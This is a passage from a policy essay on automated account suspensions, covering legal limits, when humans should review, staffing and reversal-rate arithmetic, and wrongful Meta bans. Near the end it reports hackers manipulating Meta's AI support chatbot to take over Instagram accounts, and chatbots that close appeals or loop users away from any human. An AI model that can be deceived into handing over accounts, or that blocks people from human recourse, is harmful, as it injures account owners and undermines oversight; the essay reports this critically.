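Whether a score counts as a decision depends on how the customer uses it, which makes the limit hard to apply. The same score could be a decision when one bank applies a strict cut-off and only information when another weighs it against several other factors. Genicot points out that the scoring company has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not yet know how its customers will use the score. The judgment also gives no percentage at which a customer begins to draw "strongly" on a score.

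California considered a similar rule and then dropped it. The CPPA's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) would have covered a score that a human reviewer used as "a primary factor" in a significant decision. The final rules apply only where no human is sufficiently involved. Suppose a marketplace employee examines every file that a vendor's software flags, has the power to disagree, and follows the vendor's score 98 times out of 100. The score could still be an automated decision under the SCHUFA judgment, but California's final rules would not apply, provided that she really analysed each case.

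Platforms also score their own users. In October 2023, X hid the account of the Dutch entrepreneur Danny Mekić from other users. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a court later ordered X to explain its "reputation scores", its labels and Guano, a system that records the actions taken on each account. A poor reputation score may not affect the user when the software assigns it, but may lead to a decision against them in a borderline case months later.

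The inventory should therefore include every score, the decisions that use it, and how often those decisions follow it. A platform need not offer a separate appeal against each score, but when a reviewer finds a score is wrong, the platform has to correct it in every system that relies on it. Otherwise the software may suspend the same user again the next day.

### Ten cases

The table applies the procedure to ten common automated actions. The classifications are judgements about where it would be sensible to limit automation, not statements of law.

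| Automated action | What the user loses | Covered? | Point in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam-account removal | Often a new, empty account that is easy to replace | Yes, except for new and empty accounts | Whether the user is a spammer at all |
| Permanent ban | The account, its contacts and its history, for good | Yes | Whether losing a purely social account is serious in law |
| Payout freeze | Money already earned; a late payment can do lasting harm | Yes | Whether a very short hold counts |
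| Seller delisting | All sales until the listings return | Yes | Whether the law protects a business as it does a person |
| Driver deactivation | Income from the platform until reinstatement | Yes | Little, apart from what platforms call it |
| Age-check lockout | Access until the user proves her age | Yes | Whether the software makes a decision or applies a rule |
| Child-abuse flag | The file and often the account; a report to the police is hard to take back | Yes for the account, no for removing an exact match | Whether a match says anything about the user |
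| Reduced visibility | Audience and perhaps income, often without notice | Yes for a penalty on an account, no for ordinary ranking | Where ranking ends and a penalty begins |
| Refund refusal | A sum of money, which is easy to repay | Yes above a fixed yearly total | How much money is serious, and for whom |
| Hacked-account lock | Access until the owner proves her identity | Yes | Whether a step meant to protect the user counts as harm |

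*Spam-account removal* is hard to classify because a wrongly removed user wants to dispute the accusation of spam itself. California's rules exclude spam filtering, but only if it does not replace human decision-making. A platform can avoid relying on the "spam" label by exempting accounts that are less than a week old and hold no money, purchases or messages. The exemption will apply to some honest newcomers, but they have little to lose. It could also save a lot of work on a service as large as YouTube.

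The dispute over *seller delisting* is about who the law protects. Article 22 protects natural persons, so it may help Marta if she trades in her own name, but not a limited company that sells the same cameras. California's list includes contractors, but a seller who uses a marketplace to reach her own customers may not be one. An automation boundary that specifies delisting covers both Marta and the company.

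On the ICO's reasoning, an *age-check lockout* is a decision if software estimates age from a face or from someone's behaviour, because the software is evaluating a person rather than just applying a simple rule such as "no one under 18". It will sometimes reject an adult who has no passport or driving licence to prove their age.

For a *child-abuse flag*, the platform should decide about the file and the account separately. A person may have examined the picture in the database, but nobody has yet checked how it reached this user's account, which a thief might have taken over. The platform can delete the file at once and keep the account closed during the review. Software can also misread innocent material. According to NL Times, Mekić had shared a news item about criticism of EU plans to tackle child sexual abuse material, and it contained the words "child pornography". Soon afterwards,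 other users could no longer see his account. *Shadowbanned on X* recounts that the Dutch court did not accept automated efforts to stop such material as a justification for hiding it.

*Reduced visibility* is the hardest case to define, because every ranking system shows some posts less often than others. The ICO's example of film recommendations concerns the viewer, who loses very little, but the filmmaker may lose an audience. One workable rule is that the limit covers any mark that the software attaches to an account and that lowers the account's reach while it remains, but not the ranking of individual posts.

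The law may entitle a shopper to her money back, so refusing a refund could affect her legal rights even when the amount is small. A fixed cutoff amount is arbitrary, but staff can apply it consistently. The platform should add up each user's refused refunds over a year, because twenty refusals of €15 cost her as much as one of €300.

A *hacked-account lock* involves no accusation against the user, and she may be grateful for it. But if the hacker has already changed the phone number and email address on her account, the automated recovery system may send its code to him. The limit should cover these locks to protect owners who cannot get back in through automated recovery.

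### Mistakes in classification

Each entry in the inventory should describe a decision by its consequence for the user, such as "closing an account through which the user earns money", and leave out how confident the model is. Leaving "clear fraud" outside the limit would spare people from reviewing cases that seem obvious, but it would classify decisions by the model's confidence. Marta's case would have counted as clear, since the model scored it at 0.97.

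Calling a ban "temporary" can have the same effect. Suppose a marketplace exempts fourteen-day suspensions from its limit, and its software renews 30% of them each time they expire. Of 1,000 suspended sellers, 300 stay suspended for at least four weeks and 27 for at least eight, though each suspension is officially short. The platform should record how long users are locked out, including renewals, and treat a suspension without an end date as permanent. In April 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* reported that X had to give Mekić extensive access to his data even though its restriction had been temporary. The ruling concerned access to data, so it does not settle how long a restriction must last to count as serious.

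Platforms can also overlook decisions that other companies make for them, such as identity checks, payment screening and background checks. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the SCHUFA judgment can bring a vendor that produces scores under Article 22, but a suspended user still needs someone who can reverse the result. For each vendor, the inventory should record what the vendor supplies, how often the platform follows it, and who at either company can correct a mistake. If the platform's staff cannot overrule the vendor and the user cannot reach anyone at the vendor who can change the result, the decision is still outside the limit, even if the inventory lists it.

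## Choosing human review before or after the decision takes effect

After listing the decisions its limit on automation covers, a platform has to choose when a person reviews each one. A person can decide before the penalty applies, software can freeze the account briefly until a person decides, or software can impose the full penalty and a person can hear the appeal. Any of these can satisfy the limit, but each divides the harm differently between wrongly accused users and the victims of real offenders.

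### One night under three designs

Suppose that on the Monday night when Marta lists her forty cameras, a thief takes over another seller's account and lists forty cameras that don't exist. Both sellers score 0.97, so the score doesn't distinguish them. The thief sells two cameras an hour at €400 each, and the first reviewer starts work ten hours later.

Under prior review, both accounts stay open overnight. Marta loses nothing if the reviewer judges her correctly, but twenty buyers pay the thief a total of €8,000. The marketplace can refund the buyers, and it loses little if it has not yet paid the thief. It has no comparable remedy for someone who receives threats overnight.

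Prior review also tends to happen without Marta's input. The reviewer works from the file the software assembled, which doesn't include her invoice. The marketplace could ask both sellers for proof of purchase, but asking would alert the thief, who could then withdraw his money.

With a short hold, the software freezes both accounts at once, so nobody can buy the thief's cameras while the marketplace asks for proof. Marta loses a night's sales and perhaps a morning's, but a person sees her invoice before deciding whether to suspend her. The platform must be able to undo everything the hold does, so it should hide listings rather than delete them, and pause payouts without refunding buyers.

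A hold also needs an end time and a rule for what happens if nobody has decided by then. If holds renew automatically, a backlog keeps Marta locked out indefinitely, and software alone has in effect suspended her. If holds lapse, thieves' accounts reopen before anyone reviews them. Lapsing is still the better default for most accounts, because the platform's fraud losses then rise with its backlog, which gives it a reason to hire enough reviewers. For an accusation of violence, an employee could extend the hold and record why.

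If human review comes after the decision takes effect, both sellers lose their accounts immediately, and the thief's buyers are as safe as they would be under a hold. Marta gets her account back on Thursday, after she appeals and wins. A seller who doesn't understand the notice, or who expects to lose, doesn't appeal and is locked out permanently.

The timing of human review depends on how fast each side's losses grow and whether they can be reversed. Deleting a photographer's archive calls for review beforehand, because an appeal cannot bring the pictures back and keeping them during the review harms no one. Suspected fraud in progress calls for a hold until someone can review it. For a one-day ban on commenting, later review is enough, if the limit on automated decisions covers such a ban at all.

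### What each design costs in staff

The illustrative platform's software flags 194,900 accounts a month, of which 99,900 belong to honest users. Suppose a case takes ten minutes and a reviewer has 120 hours a month for cases, which makes 720 cases each. (The earlier cost estimate assumed 130 hours and more appeals.)

$$\text{reviewers} = \frac{\text{cases} \times 10 \text{ minutes}}{120 \times 60 \text{ minutes}}$$

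Reviewing every flagged account before the decision takes effect requires about 271 reviewers. A short hold requires the same number, because a person still decides every case. Suppose instead that people review suspensions only on appeal, and that 40% of wrongly suspended users and 10% of rightly suspended users appeal. About 69 reviewers can handle the resulting 49,460 appeals (39,960 plus 9,500). The other 59,940 wrongly suspended users never appeal, so nobody reviews their cases.

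The last two rows of the table again assume that reviewers clear 80% of the honest users and 5% of the rule-breakers they see.

| Illustrative monthly figures | Prior review | Short hold | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases a person decides | 194,900 | 194,900 | 49,460 |
| Reviewers | 271 | 271 | 69 |
| Honest users whose cases nobody examines | 0 | 0 | 59,940 |
| Honest users who end up suspended | 19,980 | 19,980 | 67,932 |
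| Rule-breakers whom reviewers clear | 4,750 | 4,750 | 475 |

Review before the decision takes effect requires 202 more reviewers than later review, which costs an extra €808,000 a month at €4,000 each. It leaves 47,952 more honest users with their accounts at the end of the process, at about €17 per user. However, 4,275 more rule-breakers go unpunished, roughly one for every eleven of those honest users.

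A better model changes this trade-off considerably. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, prior review needs 146 reviewers and later review needs 19. The additional 127 reviewers save only 4,795 honest users, at about €106 each, while the number of extra rule-breakers who go free stays at 4,275, almost one for each honest user saved.

These calculations probably make prior review look better than it is, because they assume that reviewers are equally accurate at every stage. Prior reviewers usually lack the user's evidence, which reviewers have on appeal. Users whom prior reviewers misjudge also need a way to appeal. If they and the rightly suspended users appeal at the same rates as before, the platform needs about 24 more reviewers for those appeals.

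A platform with only enough reviewers for its expected caseload recovers slowly from a surge. The 271 reviewers can handle 195,120 cases a month, just 220 more than expected. If a wave of fraud raises the number of flags by a fifth for one month, they fall 38,760 cases behind and take nearly fifteen years to catch up. With 300 reviewers, the platform would clear the backlog from the same surge in less than a month.

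A platform can combine the designs to avoid most of this expense. Suppose a tenth of the flagged accounts earn their owners an income. About 27 reviewers could decide those 19,490 cases during a short hold, and another 62 could hear appeals from everyone else. The total of 89 is only 20 more than later review alone requires. The software will misclassify some earners as casual users, but they can still appeal, so they would lose time and not necessarily the account.

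### What the law permits

Article 10(5) of the European Union's Platform Work Directive requires a human being to take any decision to "restrict, suspend or terminate" the account or contract of a platform worker, such as a driver or courier, or any other decision that is equally detrimental. An automatic deactivation therefore breaks the rule even if a person hears the driver's appeal an hour later. The directive's preamble acknowledges that the GDPR already gives people a right to human intervention in automated decisions, but the directive goes further for platform workers because losing an account has a serious impact on them.

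An automated hold also appears to break the directive's rule. The preamble defines restricting an account as "any limitation" on someone's ability to work through it, including limits on access to assignments, and sets no minimum length. That wording gives a platform little support for arguing that a lock lasting a few minutes falls outside the rule, though the platform might point out that a preamble guides how courts read a directive and creates no duties of its own. The wording could also cover automatically sending a driver fewer trips as a punishment, which California's list apparently leaves out.

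This creates a difficulty when a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning. The platform can keep someone on duty to impose the hold. Covering one desk around the clock takes about 730 hours a month, or roughly six employees at 120 hours each. The person on duty can suspend the driver after a two-minute look at the report, and a colleague can examine the case properly the next day. The directive sets no minimum time for the human decision, which makes this arrangement practical but also means an employee could click "suspend" on every alert.

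It is less clear whether a human must make the decision to withhold pay. Article 11 lists a refusal to pay for work among the decisions that require written reasons, but Article 10(5) does not name it. Software could perhaps freeze a courier's earnings without a human decision, unless a court considered the freeze as damaging as a suspension. A court seems likely to take that view if the freeze covers a week's pay, and less likely if it covers a single disputed delivery.

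Article 11 provides for review after a decision, in addition to prior review. The platform must give its reasons in writing no later than the day the decision takes effect, name a contact person who can discuss them, and answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of the decision's adoption, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. If that period runs from the original decision, the deadline for correction could pass before the worker receives an answer. For example, a driver who asks for a review on the tenth day could receive the answer on the twenty-fourth.

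Self-employed workers also get the human decision. But Article 11 excludes workers who also count as business users under a 2019 EU regulation on platforms' dealings with businesses, and the preamble refers them to that regulation's rules on review. The directive probably wouldn't help Marta, because she sells cameras rather than her work.

Most workers cannot yet rely on these rules. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the 2 December 2026 deadline, according to an EUobserver count reported in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had introduced parts of the directive, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. A few days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) had listed the same four countries except Lithuania, and counted eight governments,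 including Germany's, that had not published a draft. A Commission spokesperson said most states had not notified it of any national measures, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).

The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to court, and Human Rights Watch reports that the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay with a different directive. A directive binds only states until they turn it into national law, so for now a driver in Berlin generally cannot enforce Article 10(5) against a private company. The GDPR's weaker protections still apply to her.

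National wording may also soften the rule. In July 2026, dv.ee's *Платформы довольны* (2026) reported a ministry adviser's account of the Estonian bill, under which a human would have to take part in dismissals, account blocks and limits on payment. If a platform ignored this, the worker could demand a review. Requiring a human to take part in a decision is looser than requiring a human to take it, and a right to demand a review afterwards is a mild consequence for skipping the human decision. However, the bill named payment limits, which Article 10(5) does not. Estonia's economy minister also said in ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?* (2026) that platforms would bear the burden of proof when they block a courier or driver.

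The DSA is more permissive for decisions about users who post, shop or sell. Article 20(6), in the copy that Hannes Snellman publishes, governs how a platform decides a complaint but not who makes the original decision. Software may therefore suspend Marta on its own, as long as the platform does not decide her complaint "solely on the basis of automated means".

It is less clear whether a person must read a user's complaint. In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that staff need not examine each one. They cite the DSA's preamble, which calls for complaint-handling "systems" that are subject to human review, and they think that supervising the system is the better policy. In their view, overworked moderators who must look at everything will tend to approve whatever the software decided,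 whereas a smaller, better-paid team could study representative samples and correct the model itself.

Yet they write that someone who completely loses access to a platform should generally be able to appeal to a human, with possible exceptions for spam and duplicate accounts. That is close to an automation boundary for account closures. They object to spending human attention on every hidden comment, and a limit that covers only consequential decisions largely avoids that objection.

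In the UK, the timing of review affects whether a decision counts as solely automated, but does not settle whether the platform may make it. The ICO's draft does not count human involvement that comes after a decision takes effect, so an automatic suspension with a later appeal and an automatic short hold are both solely automated. UK law permits both if the platform provides the required safeguards. A platform could therefore let software deactivate a driver in London and hear her appeal afterwards, but in Milan it would need a person to deactivate her.

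The draft sets two restrictions that could push a UK platform towards prior review. The first concerns sensitive data, such as the biometric data in a selfie check that confirms a driver's identity. A company can base a solely automated significant decision on such data only if the driver explicitly consents, or if the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Without consent, a condition of substantial public interest must also apply. The second restriction stops companies from using "recognised legitimate interest", a legal basis for pre-approved public purposes such as preventing crime, to justify solely automated significant decisions. A platform that relies on this basis to process data about suspected fraud cannot also rely on it to let software alone close the account.

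### What published reversal rates measure

In February 2026, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reported that users had filed 165 million appeals through platforms' internal systems since the Digital Services Act began to apply. Platforms reversed 30% of the contested decisions, or almost 50 million.

Later figures are higher. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a tally on a personal website, adds up figures from the reports that very large platforms filed for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes had decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of the decisions, or 39.1%. TikTok, Meta and Google dominate the total, and Google Search alone recorded 17.8 million complaints, so the average is weak evidence about a marketplace or a delivery app. The figures are also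 self-reported.

The 39% reversal rate covers only decisions that users complained about, and most users never complain. InfoCom's *Δύο χρόνια Πράξη για τις Ψηφιακές Υπηρεσίες* (2026) reports that platforms recorded more than nine billion moderation decisions in the first half of 2025. If the second half was similar, users complained about roughly one decision in 200, and platforms reversed about 0.2% of all decisions. The published numbers are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.2%, if nearly everyone with a good case complained, to about 39%, if the people who did not complain had equally good cases.

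People with good cases probably complain more often. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from a professional association for people who moderate platforms, says that deliberate offenders seldom appeal, while those who do appeal usually believe they did nothing wrong and care about the result. The same selection continues at later stages. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent dispute body, overturned about three-quarters of the decisions where it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

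A formula shows how much difference this makes. Let *e* be the share of suspensions that are wrong, *p* the share of wrongly suspended users who appeal and *q* the share of rightly suspended users who do. If reviewers make no mistakes, then:

$$\text{reversal rate} = \frac{pe}{pe+q(1-e)}$$

The reversal rate equals the error rate only when wrongly and rightly suspended users appeal equally often. On the illustrative platform, 51% of suspensions are wrong (*e*), and 40% of wrongly suspended users (*p*) and 10% of rightly suspended users (*q*) appeal, which gives a reversal rate of 81%. With the better model, only 9.5% of suspensions are wrong, but the reversal rate is still 30%, the same as the Commission's figure.

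A platform may also reverse a decision that was correct when it was made. Its rules may have changed before the appeal, and TSPA notes that reviewers often apply the new version. A website owner may also have removed the offending pages by then. Reviewers who see the same information as the software, on the other hand, may confirm its mistake. The DSA totals raise a further problem because people can also complain when a platform refuses to remove something they reported, and reversing that refusal adds a restriction.

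The effort of appealing also affects the reversal rate. TSPA explains that if an appeal takes one click, many more people will try it, even with little chance of success. On 30 November 2026 the Commission bound Meta to its commitments to simplify how Facebook and Instagram users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta has four months to comply, so its reversal rate could change noticeably in 2027 without any change in its accuracy.

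A platform that wants to know its actual error rate has to examine suspensions that nobody appealed. The illustrative platform has 145,440 of these each month, and 41% are wrong. If reviewers judge cases accurately, they could estimate that share to within about three percentage points from a random sample of 1,000. Reviewing the sample takes less than two people's time. If it reveals a pattern in the mistakes, the platform can find the other affected users and restore their accounts without waiting for appeals.

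At ten minutes each, the 45.3 million complaints reported over six months would occupy about 10,500 reviewers. Verfassungsblog puts Facebook's moderation workforce alone at 15,000. The comparison is rough, since those moderators have other work and the complaints come only from the EU. Still, it casts some doubt on the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's view, quoted by Griffin and Stallman, that appeals would overload "anything but an impractically large workforce". Most of the recorded decisions also concern content rather than accounts, so a limit covering only consequential decisions would need far fewer reviewers.

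### Ordering the queue and handling bulk appeals

If reviewers take appeals in order of arrival, a courier who cannot pay her rent waits behind someone who has lost a spare account. A platform can prioritize users who have lost income, users whose money it is holding, and accounts whose hold is about to end. TSPA notes that delays in appeals rarely add to the gravest physical dangers, because an appeal is meant to restore innocent activity, but can do serious financial harm, particularly to businesses. Reports from people under threat therefore belong in a separate, faster queue.

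If the illustrative platform receives 5,000 more appeals a month than its reviewers can handle, and they always take urgent cases first, the whole shortfall falls on the remaining users, some of whom may never get an answer. Moving any case to the front after a maximum wait prevents this, but it only spreads the delay across urgent and non-urgent cases. The platform still needs seven more reviewers to end the delay.

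Software can also help reviewers work faster. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, describe language models that summarise long evidence for human reviewers and draft explanations of their decisions. If this cut each case from ten minutes to six, the illustrative platform could handle its appeals with about 41 reviewers instead of 69. But if the summary omits Marta's invoice, the reviewer will probably refuse her appeal, so reviewers should at least open whatever the user has sent.

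The same technology helps people who want to flood the queue. Kath and colleagues warn that language models let attackers produce unique, personalised abuse in bulk, and appeals are no harder to write. If half of the illustrative platform's rule-breakers appealed, instead of a tenth, the number of appeals would rise to 87,460 and the platform would need 122 reviewers. With perfect reviewers, the reversal rate would fall from 81% to 46%. A manager could easily mistake that fall for an improvement in the model, even though the model's accuracy would not have changed.

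Rejecting appeals because a chatbot wrote them would be a mistake, since an honest courier who struggles with the platform's language has good reason to use one. Longer forms are no better, because a chatbot can complete them in seconds while a tired driver may give up. A fee would make the appeal no longer reachable. It is safer to allow one open appeal per decision and to look for signs of abuse that are harder to vary than prose, such as a bank account shared by hundreds of sellers or the same invoice with different names.

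Suppose those signals link 20,000 appeals to one fraud ring. Reading them separately would occupy 28 reviewers for a month. An employee could instead examine the shared evidence, check a sample of the accounts and reject the whole group. Under the ICO's reasoning about spot-checks, the accounts outside the sample would have had no meaningful human involvement. Some of them may belong to honest people, such as someone who bought a second-hand phone from a member of the ring. The platform can still keep to its automation boundary if it tells each user in the rejection why it linked her to the group and lets her have a person examine her case.

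Repeat appeals need a similar safeguard. The DSA lets platforms suspend people who persistently abuse the complaint system, and TSPA lists automatically rejecting appeals from such users as a common use of automation in appeals. If software also identifies the abusers, an honest user can lose their only way to reach a person. An employee should decide who is abusing the system, and new evidence, such as an invoice the user has just obtained, should reopen the case.

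## Making a human reachable

A platform can employ enough reviewers to read every appeal they receive and still leave most wrongly suspended users without help, because those users' appeals never reach a reviewer. A locked-out user has to find out what happened, file an appeal without access to her account, and get past whatever software answers first. Users of Meta's Facebook and Instagram have described failures at each of these steps.

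### Wrongful bans at Meta

In 2025, users in several countries complained that Meta had banned them by mistake and that they couldn't reach anyone to fix the mistake. Chris Penk, then New Zealand's minister for small business, said Meta had acknowledged suspending more accounts than it should have, according to the public broadcaster RNZ (2025). Meta had earlier denied any widespread problem with its AI moderation. When RNZ sent the company 18 accounts whose owners had contacted its reporters, Meta restored 15, including some whose suspensions it had already upheld on appeal. People with good cases were probably more likely to contact a journalist, so 15 out of 18 is not an estimate of Meta's error rate.

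Meta responded with new support tools, most of them automated. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta conceded that support "hasn't always met expectations" and announced a central support hub and AI assistance for "eligible" appeals. In March 2026, it launched an AI support assistant that typically replies within five seconds and can reset a password, explain why Meta removed a post, and show an appeal's status (Meta, 2026). Meta also said it would hand more enforcement to AI over the next few years, while people would "continue to play a key role" in decisions such as appeals of account disablement. That could mean that a person decides every such appeal, or that people train and check a system that decides them.

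Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, lost accounts with nearly a million followers that same month. Constantin (2026) relays the New York Times's report of her case in *Meta's AI is deleting accounts*. Meta accused her of fraud and deception, refused her appeal a week later, and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." A Meta spokesman said the company's new moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. Meta has an interest in making its new tools look accurate, and the 13% figure doesn't show how many mistakes remain. If the illustrative platform cut its wrongful suspensions by 13%, it would still suspend about 86,900 honest users a month.

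In September 2026, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a Facebook account that held 20 years of memories. *Toronto woman says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that she could reach only chatbots. TechRadar's *'It feels almost sick to me'* adds that Meta closed her appeal within minutes, ruled out another, and never named the rule she had allegedly broken. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal*, a post on the blog SmarterArticles (2026), reports that Ault suspects a hacker, but Meta has not explained the ban publicly. The ban may have been correct, but Ault had no way to find out or to respond.

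Nobody outside Meta can tell how common such cases are. A petition against wrongful bans had nearly 67,000 signatures by late October 2026, but a signature doesn't prove that the signer was wrongly banned, and most people who lose an account never sign.

### The Oversight Board's first account case

The Oversight Board, an independent panel that Meta funds, has reviewed the company's decisions on individual posts since 2020. It had no authority over whole accounts until Meta, as a pilot, referred an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers to it. Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) dates the five posts in the referral from December 2024 to July 2025. Two showed a bullseye over the face of a female journalist, and a third directed a sexual slur at her. The other two contained an anti-gay slur against politicians and a photograph of a couple apparently having oral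 sex on public transport.

Meta did not review either threat promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, and in the first review they arranged, Meta removed only the post with the sexual slur. In a second review, Meta found the bullseye posts and permanently closed the account, although it was just short of the number of strikes that triggers automatic closure.

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (4 June 2026) upheld the ban and the removal of all five posts. But the Board found that Meta's delay had exposed the journalist to "intolerable risk for a prolonged period", and that a user without her connections would have had no recourse. So victims, too, need a way to reach a person. The Board also considered the delay unfair to the account holder, who might have changed his behaviour if Meta had acted sooner. Meta had restricted his account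 ten times, but only by stopping him from broadcasting live.

The Board received more than 750 comments that met its terms for submission. Most came from users who did not understand why Meta had disabled their accounts, or who thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said they could not appeal, or that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board called these reports anecdotal. It could not test them through this case, because Meta had referred the case and the account holder made no statement.

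Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles for the whole industry rather than formal recommendations. It asked platforms to let users give written reasons for an appeal and to prioritize human review in "edge cases". It also said that an appeal is not effective if the platform reruns the same automated process with the same inputs.

Giving edge cases priority for human review is much weaker than having a person review every ban. The Board did not define "edge cases", and if software picks them, Marta's score of 0.97 would rule her out. However, the Board considered human review especially important for "one and done" violations, where a user loses the account after a single offence. A platform that sent every appeal against such a ban to a person would come close to an automation boundary for those bans, but it could still leave bans for accumulated strikes to software.

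Meta has given no detailed public answer on what it will do. In its initial statement, quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, Meta welcomed the decision and promised an update after reviewing the Board's proposals. Denver7's *Meta promised more transparency after Oversight Board criticism* reports that Meta lists several recommendations as "implementing in part" or "assessing feasibility". Those probably come from earlier cases, since the June decision made no recommendations. In late October, Meta had still not answered RNZ's question about whether it would adopt the Board's June proposals, according to FutureFive's *Businesses exhaust options over suspended Meta accounts* (2026).

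In October the Oversight Board began a study of language models in content moderation, and in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) it asks for views on appeals and on when software should pass a case to a person. On 2 December it announced a second account case in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). A human reviewer had made the decision in that case and the user did not appeal, so it is likely to reveal more about Meta's rules than about access to a person. Users still cannot bring account bans to the Board themselves. McConnell, a Board member, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that the Board does not yet have a mandate to accept such cases.

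### A notice the user can answer

A useful notice names the rule, the post or action that broke it, and the part software played in the decision. Article 17 of the DSA requires most of this. A service that restricts a user's content or account for illegality or a breach of its terms must send her a clear and specific statement of reasons by the time the restriction takes effect. The statement has to cover:

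- what the restriction is and, where relevant, how long it lasts
- the facts behind it
- any use of automation in detecting the problem or making the decision
- the law or contract term that the service relied on
- how to challenge the decision

The statement must be precise enough for the user to challenge the decision effectively. A service need not provide one if it lacks the user's electronic contact details, or if the decision concerns deceptive commercial content sent in bulk.

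Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires companies to give people information about significant decisions that software alone makes about them. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), also in draft, explains that this means information about the particular decision, so a company can't just repeat its privacy notice. The information should cover the factors that contributed to the decision, any profiling, and any influence from another company's data.

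Meta disabled the Instagram accounts of two Maryland users, who told WMAR-2 News, a Baltimore television station, that they never got a clear explanation. One said Meta had cited privacy and security reasons for not telling her why her own account was disabled. Meta restored both accounts after the station contacted the company.

Companies have a reason to withhold some details. A columnist in The Irish Times, whom Google had locked out of Gmail for alleged spam, conceded that a fuller explanation would make the system easier for bad actors to evade. But a platform can identify the offending item without revealing how its model works. Jane Ross-Davie, a New Zealand nutrition coach, waited nine months to learn that a video of her toddler on a beach had triggered her suspension. If Meta had named the video at the start, she could have explained it, and an abuser would have learned little about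 the software. Fraud cases are harder, because a thief who learns that he was flagged for a new laptop, a new location and forty listings knows what to avoid next time. The platform can still state these facts and withhold the thresholds and weights.

To check whether suspension notices work, an employee can read a hundred appeals and count how many address the reason for the suspension. If most are denials from users who don't know what they are accused of, as the Gmail columnist's first appeal was, the notice has failed, even if every user opened it.

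The notice also has to reach the account's owner. A hacker may have changed the contact details, so the platform should send the notice to older addresses and phone numbers too. Otherwise, owners will contact the platform weeks later to ask why they cannot log in.

### An appeal form outside the account

A locked-out user needs a form on the open web, or a link in the notice that works without a login. Under the Board's principles, users should still be able to see the reasons and reach the appeal route after a permanent ban. Meta's AI assistant is least available to people who have lost their accounts. According to a September 2026 copy of the company's *Customer support* page, logged-in users can use the assistant worldwide, but logged-out users can use it only in "select cases" in the United States and Canada.

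Commenters told the Board that after being banned, they had opened new accounts to buy Meta Verified, a paid subscription that promises support by email or chat. Some said Meta then disabled the new accounts because banned users may not open them. A platform can detect when banned users can't otherwise reach a human by looking for new accounts that contact support within hours of a ban on the same device.

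An open form also attracts hackers, so the platform has to check who is appealing. It should ask for evidence from before the account was taken over, such as an old payment receipt or a previous email address. The identity check may itself be abused. Lauren Anderson of Colorado told Denver7 that a hacker had taken over her Facebook account, and that she and her husband found signs that someone had uploaded illegal images during what looked like a verification step.

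The form needs room for the user's reasons and documents. Under Article 20 of the DSA, online platforms other than small ones must run an accessible complaint system that helps users submit precise and well-supported complaints. Article 22C gives people in the UK a right to make representations, which the ICO interprets in its draft as a chance to explain their side and supply anything the company missed. A form with only a "request review" button has no room for either. The European Commission has raised a similar objection in its case against Meta's appeals system.

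Identity checks can make an appeal process look more thorough than it is. AARP, the American organisation for older people, describes an Instagram user who had to confirm her contact details and turn her face from side to side for a camera. Instagram rejected her appeal by email within minutes. Such checks establish who the user is but don't help decide whether she broke a rule. A platform can test whether anyone reads the evidence by comparing reversal rates for appeals with and without new documents, such as invoices or hotel bills. If the documents make no difference, reviewers are probably ignoring them.

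Users must also be able to read and complete the form. The Board asks for notices in a language the user understands, and the ICO's draft tells companies to consider the needs of the people they make decisions about. A blind user who can't centre her face in the frame, or someone who can't turn her head, may be unable to complete a face scan, so the form needs another way to prove identity.

Overall averages can hide these failures. Suppose 5% of a platform's suspended users don't speak any language the form supports, and only 10% of them reach a person, compared with 42% of everyone else. The overall rate is still about 40%. The platform has to measure the rate separately for each language, for people who use screen readers, and for people who ask for another identity check.

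### Getting past the chatbot

A chatbot is useful for answering simple questions, finding the right form or translating a notice. It becomes an obstacle when it can end the conversation and the user has no other way to get help. Every screen should offer a way to send the case to a person, and the chatbot should not be able to close an appeal. The founder of an advocacy group told Denver7 that Meta's assistant had given her a link that didn't work and then sent her back to the assistant. The platform's logs would show such a loop as several visits to the same page followed by no further activity, which a careless analyst might count as a solved problem.

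Giving the chatbot more power would also create risks. If a chatbot can restore accounts, anyone who deceives it may be able to steal them. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to Constantin.

Users also need to reach someone who can reverse the decision. Tallulah McLean, a make-up artist in Auckland, got two calls from overseas call centres after she threatened Meta with legal letters, but the callers told her they could do nothing and that she should wait (RNZ, 2025). A platform that counted those calls as human contact would record two successes, although neither caller could reverse the suspension.

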